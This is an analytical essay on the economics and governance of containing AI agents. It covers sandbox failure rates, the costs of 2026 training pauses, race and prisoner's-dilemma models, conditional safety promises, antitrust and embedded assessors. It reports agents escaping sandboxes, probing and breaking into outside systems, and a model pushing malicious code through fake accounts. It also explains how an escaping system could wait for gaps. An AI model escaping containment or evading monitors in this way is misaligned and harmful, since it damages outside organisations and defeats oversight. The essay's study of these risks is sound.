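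XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree over whether training or awareness explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. Training probably explains some of the improvement, but it is unclear how much, so a company shouldn't loosen a sandbox because of the 3.1%.

#### Cheap improvements

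Siren also shows that telling a model about its sandbox helps. 杨 reports that models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when their instructions described its type and limits and told them to stop and report when they lacked permission. Combining these instructions with a tool for reporting weaknesses and Anthropic's automatic reviewer reduced unjustified use to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

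Like any clean result, those zeros don't prove that the true rate is zero. The evaluation has just over 1,700 scenarios. If each model faced all of them and they were independent, the true rate could still plausibly be nearly 0.2%. But the scenarios use only 26 different weakened sandboxes, and if all the scenarios in one sandbox tended to turn out alike, the highest plausible rate would be closer to 11%. Anthropic warns that the results are not real-world probabilities and that these measures don't replace repairing the sandbox.

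### Whether every boundary must eventually fail

Critics who think containment only buys time can point to a mathematical proof. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, published in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can reliably contain every possible superintelligent one. They relied on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

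1. Assume a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, the checker always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, and write a second program that runs the first one and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program causes harm only if the first one finishes, so the checker's answer about harm also reveals whether the first program finishes.
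4. The checker could therefore solve Turing's problem for every program, which is impossible. So no perfect checker exists.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to a checker that must be right about every program, whereas a cautious checker can refuse any program it can't decide about. An allowlist works in much the same way, though it blocks some harmless actions. The proof also assumes that programs can run without limit. If a company stops every job after an hour, anyone can run a job to find out whether it finishes in that time, but this doesn't help if the job does harm while it runs.

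Most barriers work without predicting harm. A proxy that blocks every destination except one does so regardless of what the agent intends or whether its program will finish. The proof is more relevant to monitors, and to people who have to judge whether a system's output is safe to use. A barrier can keep a program out of the payroll database, but blocking access doesn't establish whether a chemical recipe the program legitimately returns is dangerous.

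The practical argument against containment is harder to answer. People write and configure every barrier, and they make mistakes. A system can escape through a single serious mistake, so defenders have to find them all. As systems improve, they find mistakes nobody knew about. OpenAI's strongest models have already found ways out of virtual machines that the company had hardened against them.

Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. At Mozilla, each round of searching left fewer bugs, but a better model still found plenty. If the code enforcing a boundary is small enough, engineers may also be able to prove parts of it correct, as Garby and colleagues did for their interpreter. But a proof covers only the properties and assumptions written into it, and people will still act on what the system produces. A sufficiently capable system could probably defeat any boundary that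 also lets useful work through, though nobody knows how capable it would have to be.

### When an imperfect boundary is enough

A boundary can be worth having without being perfect. In the earlier example of a company with 20 agent failures a year, limiting each loss to $50,000 instead of $5 million cut the yearly total from $100 million to $1 million. Suppose the wall itself fails in one case out of a hundred:

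**20 × (0.99 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $5 million) ≈ $2 million**

The loss doubles, but containment still prevents 98% of the damage. By this reasoning, the critics' argument doesn't justify leaving today's coding assistants unrestricted. Containment that holds for a year also gives researchers a year to work on alignment.

The calculation assumes that the containment is no more likely to fail on a dangerous day than on any other. That assumption fails if the system is looking for a way out, because it can keep probing, wait for a gap, and act when it can do the most damage. If it can escape whenever it chooses, a deliberate attack would do as much damage as it would with no containment, even if the containment stops 99% of ordinary accidents.

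Containment that fails in one case out of a hundred isn't good enough when a single failure could kill thousands of people. Learning from the first failure would come too late to prevent those deaths.

A wall may also lead people to give the agent more access, which would weaken the reply. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies will have a much stronger reason to deploy them, provided that they can make the products safe. Suppose the company in the example trusts its wall and gives its agents access to systems where a failure could cost $500 million instead of $5 million. If the wall still fails once in a hundred cases, the expected loss rises to about $101 million a year, slightly more than before the company had a wall.

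## What containment costs a company and why rivals pay too little for it

A company that restricts its agents gives up some of their usefulness. For a frontier company, containment also takes engineers' time and computing power and causes delays, during which rivals may keep working.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paid in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work to improve security:

| Company | Work it stopped | How long |
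|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most new product features | April to early summer, for most teams |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | All training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |

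After the July incident, OpenAI restarted each job only once it met a tougher security standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs involving Astra or hacking research were still paused on 18 August.

OpenAI's September halt was its second in three months, and the company expects to need more (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). A gap in the network restrictions on a training run caused the halt. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

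OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after repairing the flaws that its own agents had found in the new boundaries, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the most advanced models also restarted. The halt covered all training of the most capable models, so it presumably interrupted the large run that had resumed in August.

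The direct costs seem modest. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI used $4–15 million of computing power to investigate the July incident. *What Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the initial investigation at about $7 million and predicts that the larger costs will come from teams dropping their other work and from the new precautions.

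In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. If the engineers stayed for ten weeks on average, they spent about 29 engineer-years, which would cost $29 million at an assumed $1 million per engineer per year. The features they would otherwise have built may have been worth more.

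Delay can cost a company far more than investigation or wages. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $500 million a month until a rival matched it. If the rival's release date doesn't change, a two-week delay costs about $250 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might care much more about its release date than about engineering costs.

Monitoring costs money for as long as the models run, unlike a pause, which ends. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watch, though the share varies a lot between jobs. If a company has a fixed number of chips, adding such monitoring leaves the models with about 83% of the computing power they had before (100 ÷ 120), so a job that took 30 days takes 36. OpenAI relies on monitoring, which isn't itself containment, to decide when to stop a run. Containment itself can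 add less delay. In tests of Airlock, for example, putting the enforcer in its own machine lengthened whole tasks by about 7%.

#### Chips that moved to other models

A company that restricts one model can use its chips for others. On 7 August, OpenAI limited Astra to its more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning jobs analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by about 2%.

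The chips may have done less valuable work on other projects, since Astra was presumably the model OpenAI most wanted to finish. But the restriction held back Astra much more than it held back OpenAI's research as a whole. This makes such restrictions easier for companies to accept, and it also limits how much they slow AI development, because researchers move to models that don't yet need the same protection.

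#### The price of acting late

The 2026 figures probably overstate what containment has to cost. For instance, they include the investigation of the accident, which stronger containment might have prevented. OpenAI also had to go through its research jobs one by one because it had built its systems around shared services and had to separate the jobs later. A company that separates its jobs from the start would avoid much of that disruption, although its researchers would work under the restrictions for longer.

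### A game between two companies

Competition can stop each company from paying for containment, even if containment is worth its cost for the industry as a whole. Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a market worth 100, and one of them will win all of it. Each decides whether to contain its systems. A company's own accidents cost it 8 on average without containment and 1 with it.

If both companies make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one contains its systems, it works more slowly and wins 35% of the time. A company's average payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus its accident loss:

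| | If the rival contains | If the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The company contains | 50 − 1 = 49 | 35 − 1 = 34 |
| The company doesn't | 65 − 8 = 57 | 50 − 8 = 42 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets 8 more by leaving its systems uncontained. The rival is in the same position, so neither company contains its systems and each gets 42. Each would have gotten 49 if both had contained their systems. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

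The result depends on two amounts. Containment saves a company 7 in accident losses, but adopting it costs 15 in lost chances of winning (50 − 35). A company contains its systems when the saving is larger, so changing either amount can reverse the outcome:

| Case | Accident loss saved | Cost of falling behind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7 | 15 | Neither contains, 42 each |
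| A company that contains alone wins 48% of the time | 7 | 2 | Both contain, 49 each |
| Accident losses rise to 25 uncontained and 3 contained | 22 | 15 | Both contain, 47 each |

With the original accident losses, a company needs assurance about its rival only if it expects containing alone to leave it with less than a 43% chance of winning. The key question is therefore how much containment slows a company down, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI lost weeks on its most important models, but most of the chips it took away from Astra were soon in use elsewhere.

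The game also helps explain why companies act late. An expected loss of 8 could mean a 10% chance of an accident that costs 80. A company that has never had a serious accident may find 10% believable. After an accident, it may raise its estimate to about 31%, even though its systems are no more dangerous than before. The expected loss is then 25, which makes containment worthwhile.

Replit fits this pattern. It was technically able to separate development databases from live ones earlier, but did so only after the deletion.

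Real competition is less stark than the game. Several AI companies can survive at once, so a company doesn't usually lose the whole market after one slow quarter. A company can also contain its riskiest work without containing everything. Both facts make falling behind less damaging. But the game also leaves out harm to anyone except the two companies, and it treats an accident as a loss the winner can absorb.

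### When a disaster affects everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which an accident could ruin everyone. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so every precaution makes winning less likely. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing.

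Suppose each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, and no team sees any value in a rival's success. If two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, each chooses 0.25 and the chance rises to 75%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know both abilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. A team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because with any more it could lose to a rival that took no precautions. Two random abilities differ by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know neither ability.

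The safety level the leader can choose also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. If each team regards a rival's safe success as half as good as its own, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6. The other team could still win by being reckless, but it would do no better than if it let the safer leader win.

How much a team loses by falling behind matters as much here as in the two-company game. If abilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more relative to corner-cutting, and two teams that know nothing about their abilities can both choose full safety.

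Frontier companies publish benchmark results and sell their AI models to the public, so they know roughly how close their rivals are. Their situation resembles the more dangerous version of the race model. But the race model assumes a single race with a final winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to what the others do. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It is more useful for identifying what makes a race dangerous than for estimating the chance of disaster.

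### Losses that fall on other people

A company may underinvest in containment even if it has no rivals. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that poor security often has more to do with incentives than with technology. The people who could protect a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails.

One of his examples compares banks in different countries. If an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison is useful because the banks had access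 to much the same technology.

Anderson also noted that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop that computer from being used to attack somebody else. An escaped agent raises the same problem. Reuters reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of them presumably had to check their own systems, and the cost wouldn't appear in OpenAI's accounts unless it compensated them.

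Courts may make the company pay for some of the loss. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. But legal claims are slow and uncertain, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, so outsiders bear any damage beyond that.

#### How much protection a company buys for itself

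Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb calculated how much a company should spend to protect itself in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In one simple version of their model, each extra dollar of protection cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion. If the expected loss without protection is *L* and the company spends *z*, its total cost is:

**L × e^(−kz) + z**

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k* measures how effective the spending is. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of loss, which happens when *z* = ln(*kL*) ÷ *k*. For an expected loss of $100 million, this gives:

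| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Nothing | $100 million |
| $2.72 | $37 million | $37 million |
| $10 | $23 million | $10 million |
| $100 | $4.6 million | $1 million |

Gordon and Loeb found that, under two broad families of assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. A company gets poor value from buying a lot of weak protection, and needs only a little if the protection is very effective. But Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the ceiling can be higher under other assumptions. The 37% figure is a rule of thumb for a company's own interests, and many companies should spend much less.

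Counting outsiders' losses raises the amount worth spending on containment. Suppose the same accidents would also cost other people $900 million, bringing the total expected loss to $1 billion. In the second row of the table, the company still spends $37 million, and $368 million of the total loss remains. If it had to count everyone's losses, it would spend $122 million, and only $37 million of loss would remain. The additional $85 million would prevent $331 million of damage, but 90% of that benefit would go to other people.

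The company in this example has no competitor. If it had one, it would also have to consider the sales it might lose while spending the money.

#### Protection that buyers can't see

Anderson also applied an idea from the economics of used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Software buyers have the same difficulty judging security. When early customers attract later ones, a software company can also profit from releasing a product quickly and fixing it later.

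AI agents fit this description well. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products by researchers at several universities, found that 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests and 23 had no published information about outside testing. Some of those products may have excellent sandboxes, but a customer who wants to pay for better containment can't easily find out which ones.

### What companies and users do in practice

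The best-known coding agents have sandboxes or approval prompts, but Li and colleagues found no strict internal divisions in them. Companies have adopted the protections that users notice least or find helpful, and have mostly left out those that can stop an agent from finishing its work.

OpenClaw spread quickly even though it had no network filtering when Pirch and colleagues examined it. Within about three months of its first release in November 2025, more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project, a rough measure of interest. Many of its users evidently cared more about its abilities than about the damage it could do.

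OpenClaw is weak evidence about competition between frontier companies, because it is free software and its users bear much of the risk themselves. Nvidia also built NemoClaw, which runs a similar agent under much stricter controls, so at least one company thought there was demand for a safer version.

#### The warnings at OpenAI

The most direct evidence of racing comes from inside OpenAI. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a Financial Times report based on interviews with more than half a dozen people who knew about the matter. They said OpenAI used increasingly aggressive training methods as it raced Anthropic to develop the most sophisticated cybersecurity abilities. Some said OpenAI had been warned that its approach could lead to a hacking incident, after models got out of their environments in earlier tests.

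OpenAI had worked hard on containment, however. On 1 July, ten days before agents broke into Hugging Face, one of its engineers gave a public talk about sandboxes and the danger of overzealous agents. The Stack reports that he recommended small virtual machines and considered security more important than performance. The agents got around the sandbox through a shared service.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents hadn't needed access to that service because they could have asked a person or another agent to put the packages they needed in a read-only location. This would probably have been cheap to build, but researchers would have had to wait for packages. If OpenAI considered this option and rejected it because of the delay, its decision would closely fit the two-company game, but there is no public account of that.

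The warnings are hard to interpret. The people who described them were anonymous, and a large company receives many warnings, most of which probably come to nothing. OpenAI's own account of the June alert is better evidence because it confirms that staff let the evaluation continue. Competition may have made them reluctant to stop it, or they may have misunderstood what they were seeing, which could also happen at a company with no rivals.

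### Evidence that companies will pay

The pauses of 2026 suggest that companies can slow down despite competition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, points out that both companies paused while reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings. They had strong reasons to show investors rapid progress, and they risked losing customers to a rival with a better model.

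OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity concerns. Forlini notes that OpenAI's rules committed it to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI could have rewritten those rules first. Anthropic rolled back its own commitment to pause in February, citing the problem of one developer pausing alone, but still paused some training in the summer.

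A share offering may even encourage caution. Investors about to buy into a company will want to know what another serious accident could cost them, and customers may avoid a supplier that seems to have lost control of its models. Both concerns increase the accident loss in the game. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to seem attentive to safety without delaying so long that customers leave.

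The summer pauses still fit the game, because they followed accidents that made the danger harder to dismiss. They were also short and partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. But he objected to relying on ad hoc decisions and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

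Anthropic's effort in April is stronger evidence against the pessimistic view, because it began before the company knew of any of the incidents. The company says it put security work ahead of research where necessary. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that Claude Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

But those attackers threatened something Anthropic owned. In that effort, Anthropic did most to protect its own systems, model weights and customer data, and missed outside evaluations, where the eventual victims were other organisations. We would expect that pattern if Anderson's argument is right, but one company's oversight isn't enough to show that it is. Anthropic may have overlooked the evaluations simply because they ran on somebody else's computers.

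Containment can also help a company compete. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so developers could let the agent work with fewer interruptions. In the game, the only company to contain its systems might then win more than half the time, and it would adopt the sandbox to increase sales even if accidents cost it nothing.

That advantage is mostly limited to products. Customers notice when an agent stops asking for permission every few minutes, but they don't see the sandboxes where a company trains its next model. The researchers who use these sandboxes notice them mainly when a package is missing or a job takes longer to start. A company therefore has much less commercial reason to improve them before an accident, even though the models inside have fewer safeguards than any model customers use.

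## What companies can agree among themselves

In the two-company game, both companies do better if both contain their systems, but neither wants to be the only one to do so. A company can try to escape this problem by making its precautions depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a promise of this kind. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, while Anthropic expects to slow down if its rivals do.

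### Two conditional promises

OpenAI's promise is in its voluntary rules on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated 15 April 2025, has a clause about other frontier developers. It applies if one of them develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

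- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to validate this.

The clause is slightly broader than the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which mentions only a rival's release of such a system. Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because the internal group that reviews safeguards considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written partly for European law, keeps the Preparedness Framework in use.

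Anthropic's statement of 4 June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, describes systems that would let frontier developers verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed. If these existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a commitment, and the verification systems don't exist yet. In February, Anthropic had rolled back a firmer commitment to pause.

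#### The case for conditions

The game shows why a conditional promise might work. A company that leaves its systems uncontained while its rival contains its own gets 57, more than the 49 each gets if both contain. But if each company can see what the other is doing and will match it, neither can get 57 for long. The realistic outcomes are then 49 each if both contain their systems or 42 each if neither does, and both companies prefer 49.

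OpenAI's clause has a different justification. Criminals will tend to use whichever model is least protected. If a rival sells a model that helps anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same requests, and it still loses customers.

#### The case against

That argument is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for containment. A criminal who can use a rival's model doesn't need OpenAI's, so OpenAI's model adds little to the danger. But the damage from accidents adds up. A rival's agents breaking into a hospital's computers wouldn't reduce the damage OpenAI's agents would do if they got out too. OpenAI could therefore seldom loosen its sandboxes without breaking its own condition about overall risk.

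The clause might also let one careless company weaken safeguards at the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. OpenAI would also be the one judging whether its safeguards were still stronger, probably while under pressure to release something. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

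Anthropic's promise can't lower the company's standards in this way, but it may never take effect. If every company promises to pause once the others do, they can all continue development without breaking their promises, so somebody has to set a date or a trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It also thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to take part, so a single holdout could release the others from their promises.

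### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, employees of frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their one request is that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories explain that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

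The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of these signatories stayed anonymous. By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, according to a US congressman's endorsement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

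The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing.

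Both leading companies backed the statement. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was a little more guarded, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

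The statement probably drew such broad support because it asked for so little. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree with one another. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, while another thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He doubted that "security measures" would do much good once AI systems were improving themselves.

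Still, the statement is useful evidence about the incentive problem. Employees of competing companies said publicly that competition stops their employers from slowing down, so a company can't easily claim later that it never saw the problem.

### From a request to proposed limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably, and argues that an industry racing for market share shouldn't regulate itself.

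On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are to be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

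OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

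To set limits, companies need something to measure. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published its figures going back to GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared measures was more urgent.

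Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and keep making its models more capable by other means.

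The objection also matters for containment, because two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how persistently they try to escape a sandbox. Before the July incident, reinforcement learning at OpenAI had strengthened the tendency to probe surrounding systems. A limit would improve containment more if the condition for crossing it included a boundary test, such as the ones Anthropic recommends before an evaluation.

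Publishing the figures could also lead companies to take fewer precautions. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams do this when they know how close their rivals are. OpenAI and Anthropic now know more about each other and, as of early December, have not agreed on any limit.

Anthropic's June statement allowed for either a slowdown or a pause, but its chief executive, Amodei, wants only a slowdown. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he still considered a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. His view makes a full pause unlikely even if rivals offered one. The essay's main proposals are for legislation, which the next section covers.

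### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making deals at their customers' expense, and a promise to slow down together can look like such a deal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them.

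Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this to a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. The last three rows of this table follow Felstead's analysis:

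| What the companies do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other how a sandbox failed | Low | Nobody agrees to sell less |
| Write a common technical standard for sandboxes | Low if it is open to all | It sets a method, not an amount |
| Decide separately to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each hire the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test stops another's work |
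| Sign an agreement to pause together | High | It directly limits output |

Sharing incident data carries little antitrust risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies have to leave out prices and release plans, but they don't need those to repair a package store. A technical standard could raise antitrust concerns if large companies wrote it to shut out small ones, but a rule that sandboxes must block outgoing traffic by default is unlikely to do that.

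A joint pause is much harder to defend, because the firm commitments, notifications, inspections and consequences for cheating that would make it effective would also help to prove an illegal agreement. A good motive might not protect the companies. Engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

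Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't. Fear of being sued may also discourage lawful collaboration. Felstead gives joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources as examples.

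The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use it to clarify when a pause for safety would fall under the rule of reason. Congress could go further and protect developers by requiring them to stop at defined danger levels, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead doesn't want a general antitrust exemption, which could become cover for ordinary collusion.

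Pachocki's version of common limits may carry less risk, because each company would adopt them on its own. However, a court can infer an agreement from how companies behave, so announcing matching limits after private talks might not be safe.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, but it doesn't justify weak containment. Most of what would have helped in 2026, such as companies warning one another about shared services and misconfigured test environments, needed no antitrust exemption.

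### Why a promise needs checking

A promise to match a rival works only if companies can detect cheating. Suppose both companies in the game agree to contain their systems, and one secretly doesn't. If nobody notices, it gets 57. If the other company finds out, it stops containing too, and both get 42. Where *q* is the chance of detection, cheating earns on average:

**57 × (1 − q) + 42 × q = 57 − 15q**

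An honest company earns 49, so cheating is more profitable unless the chance of detection is above about 53%. An additional penalty of 15 for companies caught cheating lowers that threshold to about 27%. Detection also has to come before the cheating company has won the market.

It is difficult to check whether a company has paused training. Anthropic writes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Containment is somewhat easier to check if an assessor has access inside the company. The assessor can choose a sandbox at random and test whether the forbidden connections are blocked. But the company could have other sandboxes that the assessor doesn't know about, so the assessor also needs records of where all the company's chips are in use.

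#### What the assessors can see and publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out the company's plan to admit assessors from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The assessors would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The last of these would also help reveal a hidden training run.

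Six people from METR began work in October, when Anthropic gave them access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

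| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, and others with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto for METR's reports, but narrow redactions | Independent, but with redactions and requested delays |

Redactions are less worrying if an independent assessor has read the original. In August, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of its ten main controls on model weights. An assessor who had seen them could at least say whether the redactions hid a serious weakness. Delays in disclosure are a bigger problem for a conditional promise, because rivals can't respond to a breach they haven't heard about.

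METR now works inside both companies, so it could compare them on the same terms. That would be very useful if each company's precautions depended on the other's. But six people can inspect only a small part of a company that runs hundreds of millions of agent sessions and tests, and a blind spot at METR would affect its reviews of both companies.

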